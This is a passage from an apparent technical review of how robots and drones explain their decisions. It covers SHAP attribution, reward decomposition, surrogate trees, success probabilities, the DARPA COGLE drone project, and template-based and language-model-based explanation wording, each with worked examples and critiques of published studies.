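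Those two participants also valued how definite the robot sounded, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Participants in general reported more trust when the robot announced a movement and then made it. But an announcement based on an outdated plan sounds just as definite, and a person who can't see the hallway may not realize it is wrong until the robot fails to turn.

A delivery robot can avoid most of this by labelling each explanation with the plan it describes and checking that label against the current plan just before it speaks or sends a message. If the plan has changed, the robot discards "I am moving left to pass a pram", but it can keep "I moved left to pass a pram" in the log until someone asks, because that is still true. For a whole swerve, the program can hold the explanation until the robot is back on its original path, then look up the decision that first made it leave. In the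 example at the start of this section, that is the decision at 0.0 seconds, and the reason is the pram.

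## Explaining the choices of a learned policy

The robot's planner had a penalty for being near the pram, so a program could look up why the robot swerved around it. A drone controlled by a trained neural network has no such penalty to look up.

Engineers often produce such a network by reinforcement learning. The drone flies in a simulator, and after each action a reward function written by the engineers returns a number, positive for progress and negative for such things as flying too close to a wall. Training adjusts the network so that its actions bring more reward over the whole flight. The expected total that follows an action is its Q-value:

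Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r₀ is the reward for that action and r₁, r₂ and so on are the later rewards. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1, which makes distant rewards count a little less.

He, Aouf and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, used reinforcement learning to train a small four-rotor drone. It took off from the centre of a simulated field scattered with large stones and had to reach a point 70 metres away. The drone earned 10 points for arriving and, at each earlier step, points for progress towards the goal, minus penalties. One penalty applied when the drone was less than five metres from a stone and grew as it got closer, until it was one metre away, which counted as a crash. After about 1,000 flights, the drone reached the goal without a collision about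 75% of the time.

The reward function is a list of reasons of a kind, but only the training program uses it, not the drone in flight. The obstacle penalty explains why the network learned to avoid stones, but not why it passed this stone on the right. The network also turned right at about 4 degrees a second when the view was empty and the goal was straight ahead. Nothing in the reward obviously favours turning right, so this habit is probably an accident of training.

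Suppose a drone with a learned policy is carrying a parcel past a church. The route around the right side is shorter, but it runs into the wind and along a row of trees. The drone goes left. At least four methods can be used to explain this choice, and they give different kinds of explanation.

| Method | What the program needs | Answer it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | The network and its current inputs | I turned left mainly because of what the camera detected |
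| Reward decomposition | Separate forecasts for time, safety and battery | Left is slower but keeps me away from the trees |
| Surrogate decision tree | A log of many decisions | An obstacle was within 5 metres and there was more room on the left |
| Chance of success | A record or estimate of how trips end | Going left succeeds more often |

### Which inputs moved the controls

Input attribution assigns each of a network's inputs a share of its output. He et al. use SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the network's command.

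Suppose the church drone's network has only two inputs. One is a depth image, in which every pixel records a distance, and the other is the direction of the goal, which lies a little to the left. The program runs the network with both inputs, with each one alone, and with neither. To leave an input out, it substitutes a neutral value, such as an empty view or a goal straight ahead.

| Inputs with their real values | Turn to the left (degrees per second) |
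|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Goal direction | 6 |
| Depth image | 8 |
| Both | 26 |

If the program adds the goal direction first, that input accounts for 6 degrees and the image for the other 20. If it adds the image first, the image accounts for 8 degrees and the goal direction for 18. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which is 12 degrees for the goal direction and 14 for the image. Shapley values always add up to the difference from the neutral output, which is 26 degrees here. Removing one input at a time would give 18 and 20 degrees, which add up to too much, as happened with the bin, the pram and the scooter.

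For n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = sum over every set S of the other inputs of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly those inputs come before input i. Every extra input doubles the number of combinations, so He and colleagues use an approximation called Deep SHAP. It needs only one backward pass through the network and is fast enough to use in flight.

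In one system, a drone's neural network receives a depth image and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle to the goal, and the drone's forward, vertical and turning speeds. It returns commands for forward speed, climb and turning. The network also condenses the image into a small set of visual features, which measure how strongly learned patterns appear. For each feature, the program calculates a Shapley value, which estimates how much the feature contributed to the command, and uses it to weight a map of where the pattern appears. It then adds the maps together and displays the result as a heat map over the image, with a short text about the command and the inputs behind it.

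At the start of one flight, the text described the action as slowing down, keeping altitude and turning right, and attributed the slowing and the turn to the angle between the drone's heading and the goal. By step 53, the drone was close to a stone, and the text attributed slowing, climbing and turning right to the image. A feature that responded to both edges of the stone contributed most to the slowing. One that responded to the stone and some of the ground contributed to the climb, and one that responded to the stone's right edge and the free space behind it led to the turn. At step 89, the drone turned left, again because of the image. The features have no names, so He and colleagues interpreted each one by looking at its map.

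The program can report "slow down" for a drone that has only just taken off, because it compares the network's speed command with the command for a reference input rather than with the drone's current speed. In the reference input, the view is empty, the goal is 70 metres straight ahead and the drone is at rest. The network's command for that input is 3.71 metres per second, so the program reports any clearly lower command as "slow down", even if the drone is speeding up. An engineer can correct the wording by comparing each command with the drone's actual movement.

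The choice of reference also changes the reasons the program gives. The reference works like a foil, since the program explains why the drone did this rather than what it would have done in the neutral case. If the church drone's neutral case already had the goal to the left, the goal direction would receive no share, and the image would receive all of the remaining 20 degrees. Both answers are correct, but the listener has to guess which comparison is being made if the answer doesn't mention its reference.

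Even with a sensible reference, the shares don't show how the inputs worked together. In the church example, the two inputs produce turns of 6 and 8 degrees alone, so 12 of the 26 degrees appear only when both are present, which the Shapley values of 12 and 14 don't show. He and colleagues acknowledge that attribution is "still pretty shallow" because it doesn't explain how the network combines its features. They also admit that some of their explanations make no sense, and blame the imperfectly trained network. That is possible, since a faithful explanation of a bad decision should look odd, but a poor approximation could also produce odd explanations.

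Engineers can learn more from explanations of many decisions than from an explanation of one. Over 20 flights and 2,858 decisions, the angle to the goal was the most important input for turning, and its contribution grew with the angle, as it should in a working controller. He and colleagues meant the pictures and texts for non-experts but reported no test of the explanations on people. They also explained only simulated flights. Outdoors, they flew a drone with a retrained network at a fixed height and no more than 1 metre per second. The drone got round a large tree and reached its goal, but the network's commands oscillated in a way they hadn't in simulation.

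Researchers still use attribution on learned policies. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied Deep SHAP to another drone policy. It preferred SHAP to LIME, which coloured obstacles on the indoor robot's map, because of SHAP's mathematical guarantees. Those guarantees cover how SHAP divides the output among the inputs, but don't ensure that anyone can understand the result. Outside robotics, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) used SHAP on a controller for industrial air compressors. It presented averages over many inputs, plots of how each input's influence changes, and breakdowns of single decisions. It recommends the breakdowns for debugging, which seems a better use of them than messages to customers.

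### Splitting the expected reward

The heat map shows that the church mattered, but not what the drone gained by going left. Reward decomposition answers that by keeping the parts of the reward separate. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the method, the designer splits the reward into named terms before training, and the Q-value splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a) + Q_battery(s, a)

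Say the church drone loses 1 point for every second of flight, 4 for every second within five metres of an obstacle and 10 for every percentage point of battery charge. Without discounting, its forecasts for the rest of the trip could be:

| Part of the reward | Go left | Go right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −30 | −22 | −8 |
| Safety | −4 | −16 | +12 |
| Battery | −10 | −13 | +3 |
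| Total | −44 | −51 | +7 |

The last column is called a reward difference explanation. It resembles the subtraction for Mill Street, but there the planner added up figures from a map, while these numbers are forecasts, learned from earlier flights, of what will happen after the turn. The program can then shorten the answer, as it did for routes with many small reasons, by giving only enough advantages to outweigh the disadvantages. Researchers call this a minimal sufficient explanation. Here the 12-point advantage in safety outweighs the 8 points of disadvantage, so the program can leave out the battery. Dividing the points by the penalties converts them back into familiar units: "Going left takes eight seconds longer, but I expect to spend three seconds less close to obstacles."

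*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a chart comparing two speeds, across four types of reward, for a robot that works alongside a person. Several of the projects it covers combine reward decomposition with another method. Combining methods makes sense for the church drone, because the table shows why left was a good choice but not what in the depth image led the network to predict trouble on the right.

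The forecasts can also be out of date, like a crowding report. The network may still expect trees that the council felled last week.

Some drones use separate networks to estimate Q-values and choose commands. He and colleagues trained theirs this way, using a method called TD3. The estimates guide training, but only the network that chooses commands has to run in flight. A decomposed Q-value for such a drone would explain what training rewarded, but the command could still differ from the one with the highest value. The program therefore needs to check the totals, as it does for routes.

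Newer work adds detail to the method and aims to reduce the preparation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each part by when it is predicted to occur. For the church drone, this could show whether it would be near the trees in the next five seconds, when an operator could still check with the camera, or close to the customer's house.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of an existing reward function and a short description of the system, and instructs it to rewrite the function as separate, named parts. This would help a company whose engineers wrote the reward as a single formula. But a language model could give a part a misleading name, such as "safety" for a term that mostly saves battery. The company can check that the parts add up to the old reward at every step, but only a person who reads the code can check the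 names. The company would still need forecasts for each part, which it could get by simulating the drone flying left and right many times under the finished policy and averaging each part's points for each direction.

### A decision tree that imitates the network

A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate a complex one. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) already discussed generating explanations from an approximate model of a policy. Decision trees are a popular choice of surrogate because each answer follows from a short series of yes-or-no questions.

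To build one, a program first records what the network did in many situations. Suppose it logs 1,000 decisions by the church drone, 600 to fly straight on, 250 to turn left and 150 to turn right. It then tries many possible questions, such as "Is there an obstacle within 5 metres?", and keeps the one that best separates the three actions. It repeats this within each group until the tree is accurate enough or too big to read. The result could be:

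| Branch | Straight on | Left | Right | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle within 5 m | 580 | 10 | 10 | Straight on |
| Obstacle within 5 m, more room on the left | 10 | 225 | 15 | Left |
| Obstacle within 5 m, no extra room on the left | 10 | 15 | 125 | Right |

To explain the turn at the church, the program follows the branch that fits the situation and reads out its conditions: "An obstacle was within 5 metres, and there was more room on the left."

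The tree matches the network in 930 of the 1,000 decisions. In the other 70, its branch leads to an action the drone didn't take, so the program must compare the tree's action with the drone's before it uses the branch. For example, the tree can't explain a left turn over open ground. Separate tests measure how well a surrogate agrees with its original overall.

A tree can also choose the same action as the network and give the wrong reason for it. The church drone's network receives a depth image, but a tree that tested single pixels would be unreadable, so the engineers calculate "distance to the nearest obstacle" and "room on each side" and give the tree those instead. The network may never have calculated either. If the side with more room was usually the sunnier side in training, and the sun disturbed the depth camera, the network could have learned to follow the disturbance, while the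 tree would still give the room on the left as the reason.

*ReShap* (2026) fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression (which estimates the probability of each action) to all the situations that the policy visited. It contrasts this with a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, which uses only linear regression. *ReShap* also calculates Shapley values, but it uses them to analyse the policy and make the surrogates easier to read, not to choose which situations to fit. Using every visited situation should make the surrogates a better guide to ordinary flights, but ordinary flights will also dominate the fit. If the drone met a washing line in three of its 1,000 decisions, adding a branch for washing lines would barely improve the tree's overall accuracy, although those three decisions could be the ones that most need explaining.

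Engineers can avoid some of this by making the policy readable from the start. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes a navigating robot that learns behaviour modes and changing reward weights, both meant to be recognisable to people. When the robot is far from its target and standing still, the expected mode balances safety and efficiency. When it turns towards the target near obstacles, the mode shifts towards safety. The evaluation compares these modes with what a person would consider sensible in the same situation. Agreement is good evidence that the modes are plausible. To test whether they are also faithful, an experimenter could force the robot into another mode and see whether its movement changes as the label suggests.

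### "It succeeds more often"

Many sections of a decision tree would mean little to a customer who only wants to know whether going left was a good idea. A chance of success is much easier to understand. The lunch robot's planner did not produce one, but a program can calculate one for a learned policy from its history of successful and failed trips.

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to estimate a move's chance of success. The simplest is to store every move and count how many belonged to successful trips. If the drone went left at the church 100 times in training and reached the customer on 95 of those trips, going left there has an estimated 95% chance of success. But the log becomes very long, and a drone rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

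Another way is to learn the probability alongside the policy. After each move, the program adjusts its estimate P:

P(now) ← P(now) + α × [φ + P(next) − P(now)]

Here φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and α sets how far each trip moves the estimate. If P is 0.80 for the current move and 0.90 for the next, an α of 0.1 raises the current estimate to 0.81. Over many trips, success or failure at the end comes to affect the estimates for earlier moves.

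The third way needs no additional memory, because it converts the Q-value directly:

P ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q ÷ R) + 1, limited to between 0 and 1

R is the total reward for finishing the task. A Q-value equal to R gives 100%, a tenth of R gives 50%, and a hundredth or less gives 0%. These percentages aren't measured success rates. For example, if a robot is certain to collect its only reward, but a delay discounts that reward to 0.59 of its value, the formula gives 89% instead of 100%. A slow, safe route can therefore seem riskier than it is.

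To test whether people prefer such figures, Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They excluded those who finished in under five minutes, leaving 183. Only 33 of these had professional experience with machine learning.

Every participant saw the same four robots in the same order: one crossing a grid-like island, one moving through simulated rooms, an arm sorting coloured objects, and a real Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a video. Each robot made two moves, explaining one in answer to a question such as "Why did you move straight?" and the other in answer to a "Why not?" question. For each move, the participant read either a Q-value or a probability, chosen at random. The Nao, for example, gave either the Q-values of moving right and left, 0.621 and 0.744, or the chances of reaching the table, 89.7% and 95.8%. Participants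 rated the explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

| Average rating | Q-values | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Little expertise (84 people), all questions | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| "Why?" | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| "Why not?" | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| High expertise (22 people), all questions | 7.33 | 8.36 |
| "Why?" | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| "Why not?" | 7.26 | 8.15 |

The groups are based on people's own ratings of their machine learning expertise. The statistical tests compare each wording with the middle of the scale, not with the other wording. Even so, a gap of more than five points between the wordings among non-experts is very unlikely to be chance. The differences between "Why?" and "Why not?" are much less certain because they are small and the two questions always concerned different moves. People may have been reacting to the situation rather than to the contrast.

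The result is also limited, because an explanation in ordinary language can easily seem more useful than a bare Q-value, and participants rated only usefulness. They were not asked to predict the robot's next move or spot a bad explanation, and Cruz and colleagues leave trust and comprehension to later work.

The Nao's answer shows why a spotting test would be worthwhile. The conversion formula turns 0.621 into exactly 89.7%, but it turns 0.744 into 93.6%, not 95.8%. Cruz and colleagues used both stored moves and converted Q-values in the study, which may explain the difference. If so, the robot compared two percentages calculated in different ways, and participants had no way to notice.

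A more basic difficulty is that success rates may not explain a delivery policy's choice. The Nao had one goal, to reach the table, so a higher Q-value largely meant a better chance of getting there. The church drone's policy also accounts for time, safety and battery. If the drone delivers the parcel on 99% of trips whichever way it goes, "Left succeeds more often" is false, and the faithful explanation is the one about the trees. Even when the percentages differ, they show only which way succeeds more often. A customer who asks why the right-hand side fails more often needs to hear about the wind or the branches.

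### COGLE and the supply drones

A person who manages several learned pilots needs to know which one to send, which is a larger question than why one of them turned left. COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) studied this choice with simulated autonomous drones that carried supplies to field units in mountains.

The project was part of a programme on explainable AI that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in May 2017. Gunning and Aha describe the early plans of all eleven development teams in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The Palo Alto Research Center led COGLE, with Carnegie Mellon University, the Army Cyber Institute and the universities of Edinburgh and Michigan. They planned a system with three layers: deep neural networks that would learn to fly, a model of human thinking in the middle that would connect the networks'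 patterns to terms people use, and an explanation layer that would present the results to users. The "common ground" in COGLE's name refers to an agreement between system and user about which terms to use and what they mean.

Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2021) developed the argument for the middle layer in *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture*. If researchers use the same kind of cognitive model for both the person and the learned pilot, they can compare the two and find where their decisions differ. An explanation can then focus on those differences. For example, a user who already knows that both drones avoid cliffs doesn't need to be told again.

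Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, published in *Applied AI Letters*, report how the project turned out. On each mission, the user had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better. The risks depended on the terrain, the flight decisions and the goals of the mission, so neither drone was the right choice everywhere. COGLE produced three kinds of explanation, shown here with an invented mission:

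| Explanation | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What (text) | What each drone does on the mission | Drone A flies round the ridge. Drone B flies over it and arrives sooner. |
| Why (text) | The competence behind the difference | Drone B can plan a climb over high ground, and drone A can't. |
| Where (map) | Places with a risk | A highlighted stretch where drone A passes close to a cliff |

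The "why" explanations drew on counterfactual experiments, which change one condition and keep the rest the same. In the invented mission, an experimenter could lower the ridge a little at a time and fly drone A again after each change. If the drone flies around the ridge whenever it is above a certain height and straight over it otherwise, the experimenter has found a limit to the drone's competence without examining the network's internals.

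This approach suits learned pilots well because it measures what they do. But like removing obstacles from a map one at a time, it can miss problems that arise only in combination. A pilot that can handle a high ridge or a strong wind alone may fail when it meets both. A statement such as "Drone A can't plan a climb" also describes a lack of skill without explaining how training produced it.

One branch of the project tested whether explanations taught people to judge the drones for themselves. Participants received the explanations after a decision, and the researchers looked at how well participants could then identify the better drone for a mission. The explanations had only a small effect, and people still did not judge the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

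Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision than after it, because so many factors interact. To benefit from an explanation of yesterday's mission, a person has to work out which parts of it still apply to today's ridge, wind and drop-off point, and remember them. If she reads an explanation of today's mission before she chooses, she can compare the two flight plans directly and check the highlighted risks on the map, without having to become as good a judge as the pilots.

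This is a reasonable interpretation of a weak result, but the study didn't test it. The indoor delivery robot with the price list provides some support, since people saw comparisons before they judged each route and were right much more often. But that task had only three quantities and fixed prices, so it was much simpler than choosing a pilot for a flight through mountains. Giving explanations before a decision is also risky, because a busy operator may accept whichever drone has the more convincing explanation. A test would have to include missions where the system recommends the wrong drone, and count how often people notice.

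In a demonstration, the project also combined knowledge from several imperfect pilots to find plans that none of them had found alone. For a company, such a plan could be more valuable than an explanation of why both available drones are unsuitable.

Counterfactual methods look for a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that these methods have so far been used only in settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. A mountain flight has many more situations to search than these settings because its terrain and weather are continuous.

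Explanations after the event can still help when the task is smaller. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) starts with an action that the user expected but the agent didn't take, then works backwards to generate an earlier situation that would have led the agent to take it. For the church drone, that could be the same approach with no trees on the right. In a user study, these generated situations significantly improved participants' ability to find what in the surroundings had caused the agent to fail. An engineer with one crashed drone has a task much closer to this diagnosis than to the one in COGLE's study, where participants had to learn a general skill of choosing pilots.

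## Turning reasons into sentences

Once a program has compared Park Path with Mill Street, it has a short list of facts. For the lunch robot, the list could be:

| Entry | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action, chosen at 12:22 | Take Park Path |
| 2 | Foil | Take Mill Street |
| 3 | Deciding term | Crowding: 0 metres on Park Path, 100 on Mill Street |
| 4 | Price of the choice | 120 metres further |
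| 5 | Source of the crowding figure | Robot 9, at 12:10 |

Few customers would want to read a table, so a program has to turn it into a sentence. It can put the values into a sentence an engineer wrote in advance, or have a language model reword the facts. A company can also skip the table and give a language model the robot's camera images or logs, so the model has to work out both the facts and the wording.

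### Filling in a template

A template is a sentence with gaps. For the lunch robot, an engineer could write:

"I took (action) instead of (foil) because (foil) had (amount) metres of (deciding term), according to a report from (time). This added (extra distance) metres to the trip."

With the values from the list, the customer would read:

"I took Park Path instead of Mill Street because Mill Street had 100 metres of crowding, according to a 12:10 report. The detour added 120 metres to the trip."

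The message is as accurate as the list, but it is stiff, and its template works only for reasons measured in metres. If the robot had avoided three high kerbs, the template would produce "3 metres of kerbs", so the engineer needs separate templates for kerbs, closures and so on.

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, developed templates for a robot that carried objects and accompanied visitors through three connected university buildings. The simplest method reads out the distances and turns of the route, as in "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". That is correct, but an office worker would probably prefer room names, and a researcher may want coordinates. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore gave the robot three settings:

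| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Abstraction (which vocabulary to use) | Coordinates; distances, angles and times; left and right turns; named places |
| Locality (which part of the route to cover) | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity (how much detail to give) | One overall statement; one statement per floor; every stretch of the route |

The program first picks the vocabulary and labels the points on the route with names from the map. It then selects the part of the route the person asked about, divides it into segments, fills in a template for each segment and joins the results with "then". For a trip between two offices on different floors, the most detailed setting produced seven clauses, including "then I took the 7th floor bridge, then I passed the kitchen". A setting for much shorter descriptions produced "I traveled 56.18 meters and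 took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." For the lunch robot, the same settings could produce "I travelled 520 metres in 291 seconds" or "I went from the shop through the park to your gate."

Rosenthal and colleagues tested the settings by generating narratives for 24 routes with all 36 combinations. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and overall statements averaged 10 to 18. The settings do change the length, but nobody tested whether people understood the narratives or picked suitable settings.

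The method also used the same wording for planned and completed routes, which a delivery robot can't do. If a fallen branch sent the lunch robot back to Mill Street, a narrative based on the original plan would describe a trip that never happened.

These narratives describe the route without giving reasons for it. *Verbalization* has templates for passing a kitchen, but none for avoiding a crowd. A suitable pattern appears in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), which concerns robots controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly. To answer a "why" question, a program changes one stored value at a time and works out what the tree would have done. If a change produces the outcome the person asked about, the original value was a reason. The explanation then follows a fixed pattern, "A because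 X. If instead Y, then B." For the lunch robot:

"The robot took Park Path because Mill Street had 100 crowded metres. If Mill Street had had 50, the robot would have taken it."

One question about a very small example tree had eight correct answers, so the method leaves some choices to the designer. It also relies on the engineers' description of how the robot's surroundings work, so the search can miss a reason if that description leaves out a connection.

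### Selecting the facts by logic and rewording them

Templates become awkward when a program must combine dozens of facts. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules to choose the facts and a language model only to reword them. The facts come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations, with rules for deriving new facts from stored ones. For example, if plan X has a cost of 0 and plan Y has a cost of 3, a rule adds the fact that Y has a higher cost.

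Their robot arm helped a person inspect trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. For each of 18 runs, a program recorded the time taken, the number of inspections and the number of times the robot was uncertain about its own inspection. For each measure, the program sorted the 18 values, found the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of them (13 runs), and labelled the values in that range typical and the rest atypical. A run counted as typical only if all three of its values were typical. A delivery company could use the same calculation to identify trips that were unusually long for their address and might need explaining.

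Another program then retrieved the facts about two runs and joined them into a narrative that was correct but hard to read, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". The language model was then instructed to shorten this text, use easier language and keep the meaning. One rewrite began "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y."

The 18 runs gave 153 pairs to compare, and the researchers tested each pair at three levels of detail. They measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences.

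| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 67.6 | 80.7 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48.2 | 84.6 |

At 150 words a minute, a listener would need about 12 minutes for the average high-detail narrative, but less than a minute for the reworded version. The language model is clearly useful for shortening. Whether it kept the meaning is less certain, because of how Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured it. They counted the words in both texts, left out very common ones, and compared the two lists of counts:

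similarity = (sum of a_i × b_i) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a_i and b_i are the number of times word i appears in each text, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The averages at the three levels were 0.71, 0.87 and 0.79, where 1 means the words appear in the same proportions.

This measure ignores word order. "Mill Street is more crowded than Park Path" and "Park Path is more crowded than Mill Street" have a similarity of exactly 1, although they make opposite claims. "The park was quieter" is a fair paraphrase of the first sentence, but its similarity to that sentence is only about 0.3. The scores therefore show that the model stayed on the subject, but not that it kept every comparison the right way round.

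The researchers also read through the explanations for major oddities. One had 941 words and a readability score of −147, worse than the original's −18. They recommend that anyone using the method inspect its output and adjust the instructions. They did not test the explanations on users.

Even a perfect paraphrase can mislead if the original vocabulary is unclear. "Cheaper" in these explanations meant that the robot had been uncertain about its inspections less often, which no reader would guess. The model couldn't correct this because the narrative contained only the word and a number. For the same reason, a delivery company should rename "path cost" before a model paraphrases it as "the park was cheaper".

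For the lunch robot, the narrative would state that Park Path is longer than Mill Street, less crowded and better overall. The model could then write:

"Park Path is 120 metres longer than Mill Street, but it has no crowd and was the better route."

That is a comparison, and the customer has to work out the reason herself. If she asks "why?", the model will probably give crowding as the reason, since it is the only advantage in the text. On a route with four advantages, it would have to guess which ones mattered. The program can prevent this by storing "crowding decided the choice" as a separate fact, as entry 3 in the lunch robot's list already does.

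### Giving the model an image or a log

A model that writes explanations directly from a camera image doesn't need an ontology or access to the planner. *Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) describes such a system, built for a small indoor robot. One network writes a caption for the camera image, another produces a heat map of important areas in the image, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turns the caption and a summary of the heat map into one spoken sentence.

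The model's instructions are to begin the sentence with "I see" and end it with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". The ending sounds like the robot's decision, but the model picks it to suit the scene and receives no data from the planner. In the published procedure, the robot also speaks the sentence before it updates its path, so the model couldn't have described the new path. The researchers also ran the system while a person was driving the robot, when any reason for a turn was the driver's.

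Of the 30 students and staff in the study, 73% agreed that the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, and 67% said their trust increased. These ratings measure how plausible people found the sentences. Sotomi and colleagues also compared the system's output with labels for 196 images and found 82% agreement, but they scored each image only as positive or negative, so this comparison can't show whether a sentence gave the real reason for a turn.

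At the corner where the lunch robot turns into the park, such a system might produce:

"I see a path with trees and two people talking, so I'll take the quiet way round."

The crowd on Mill Street is out of the camera's view, so the model has no information about it. "Quiet" happens to be close to the real reason, but the robot would produce much the same sentence if it had turned into the park because Mill Street was closed.

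Logs are a better source because they can contain the decision itself, but they are very long. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes several ways to shorten them. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the log for entries related to the question and gives the language model only those. Another is to detect important events as they happen and store a record of each.

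*Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) organises a robot's records as a tree. The lowest level holds raw data from each moment, such as the robot's position, current action and goal. Higher levels group these moments into events and goals, with short summaries written by fixed rules. On the real robot, though, a language model also condensed the details of each action, so a mistake there could pass into the summaries above it. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) uses a language model to announce a robot's behaviour, estimate risks and analyse failures, and varies the detail for users from beginners to experts.

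A search can return true entries and still miss the one that matters. Suppose the lunch robot's log contains these lines:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 12:10 | Robot 9 reports 100 m of crowding on Mill Street |
| 12:21 | Battery at 58% |
| 12:22 | Route chosen: Park Path |

A search for "Park Path" and the minutes around 12:22 could return only the last two of the three log lines. The model might then write "I took Park Path to save battery," which is wrong, since the longer route probably uses more. With all three lines, it would probably mention the crowd, but it would still be inferring the reason from the order of events. The model can report the reason without inferring it only if the log includes the planner's comparison of the two routes.

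### What the robot guide dog's model could see

The robot guide dog built by Young and colleagues bases its messages on both camera data and the robot's actual planned path, which gives them a firmer basis than a caption. An object detector lists each obstacle's type, its distance and how far it is to the left or right. Nav2 supplies the planned waypoints, each with a position and a heading, and a program turns these into phrases such as "forward 3 m, then turn left". A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives this information as text and writes the message.

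Young and colleagues chose a language model over templates because its wording is more flexible. They told it to keep to the eight-word limit and to describe distances as close, near or far. One of their sample messages is "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward." It has nine words and gives the distance in metres. A second sample also has nine words, so the model didn't always follow the instructions.

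Each of the 12 participants walked the hallway six times, once in each direction with each of three versions. After every walk they rated 14 statements about trust and seven about the explanations.

| | Obstacles only | Obstacles and path | Obstacles and path, more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frames per message | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Seconds between messages | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.74 | 3.26 |

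The first two versions differ only in the path, so they are the fairest test of whether describing the planned movement helps. Satisfaction was 0.44 points higher with the path, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants rated the explanations with the path as significantly more complete. Between the two versions with a path, the slower one scored significantly higher for satisfaction (corrected p = 0.038), but its lead in trust, 3.81 against 3.49, was not quite significant (corrected p = 0.063). The middle version looks like the best choice, though 12 people are too few to be confident.

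Participants who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more, with a correlation of 0.95. Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust, but the correlation can't establish this. Participants gave both ratings just after the same walk, so a smooth walk could have raised both, and some of the trust questions were about how well the robot communicated.

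The comments are more useful for wording. Participants liked to hear about an obstacle first and then what to do about it. The two blind or visually impaired participants preferred "near" or "coming up" to exact distances, which one of them found hard to picture while walking. They also liked hearing about an obstacle twice, once from far away and again close up, and one wanted to know how big it was. Some sighted participants wanted numbers. Others suggested counting in steps. A template system could offer most of this through an abstraction setting like the one in *Verbalization*.

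The detector didn't recognise walls or support beams, so they were missing from the model's data, and some participants had minor collisions with them. "Clear path ahead" could therefore mean only that the detector had listed nothing in the way.

The other gap is that the model received obstacles and waypoints but none of the costs that led the planner to choose those waypoints. One of the paper's example messages is "Chair on left, moving right". Most listeners will think the robot is moving right because of the chair. They will often be correct, but the robot might be moving right only because the hallway turns there. Any reason this model states or implies is inferred from two things that happened together. To find the actual reason, a program would have to remove the chair from the map and run the planner again, as it can for the bin and the pram.

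The model received even less information in the version without the path. One sample message ended with "Continue forward safely", although the model had no data on where the robot was going next.

### Accuracy, flexibility, delay and cost

| | Template | Selected facts, reworded by a model | Model given images or logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same as the stored reason | Correct facts, but rewording can change them | Can be wrong about the scene, the reason or both |
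| Flexibility | Only the cases engineers prepared | Can shorten, simplify and rephrase | Can attempt any question |
| Delay | Milliseconds | About 10 to 20 seconds | About 20 seconds on average for the camera system |
| Main cost | Engineers' time for templates and map labels | An ontology and a computer that can run the model | Running the model, and finding its mistakes |

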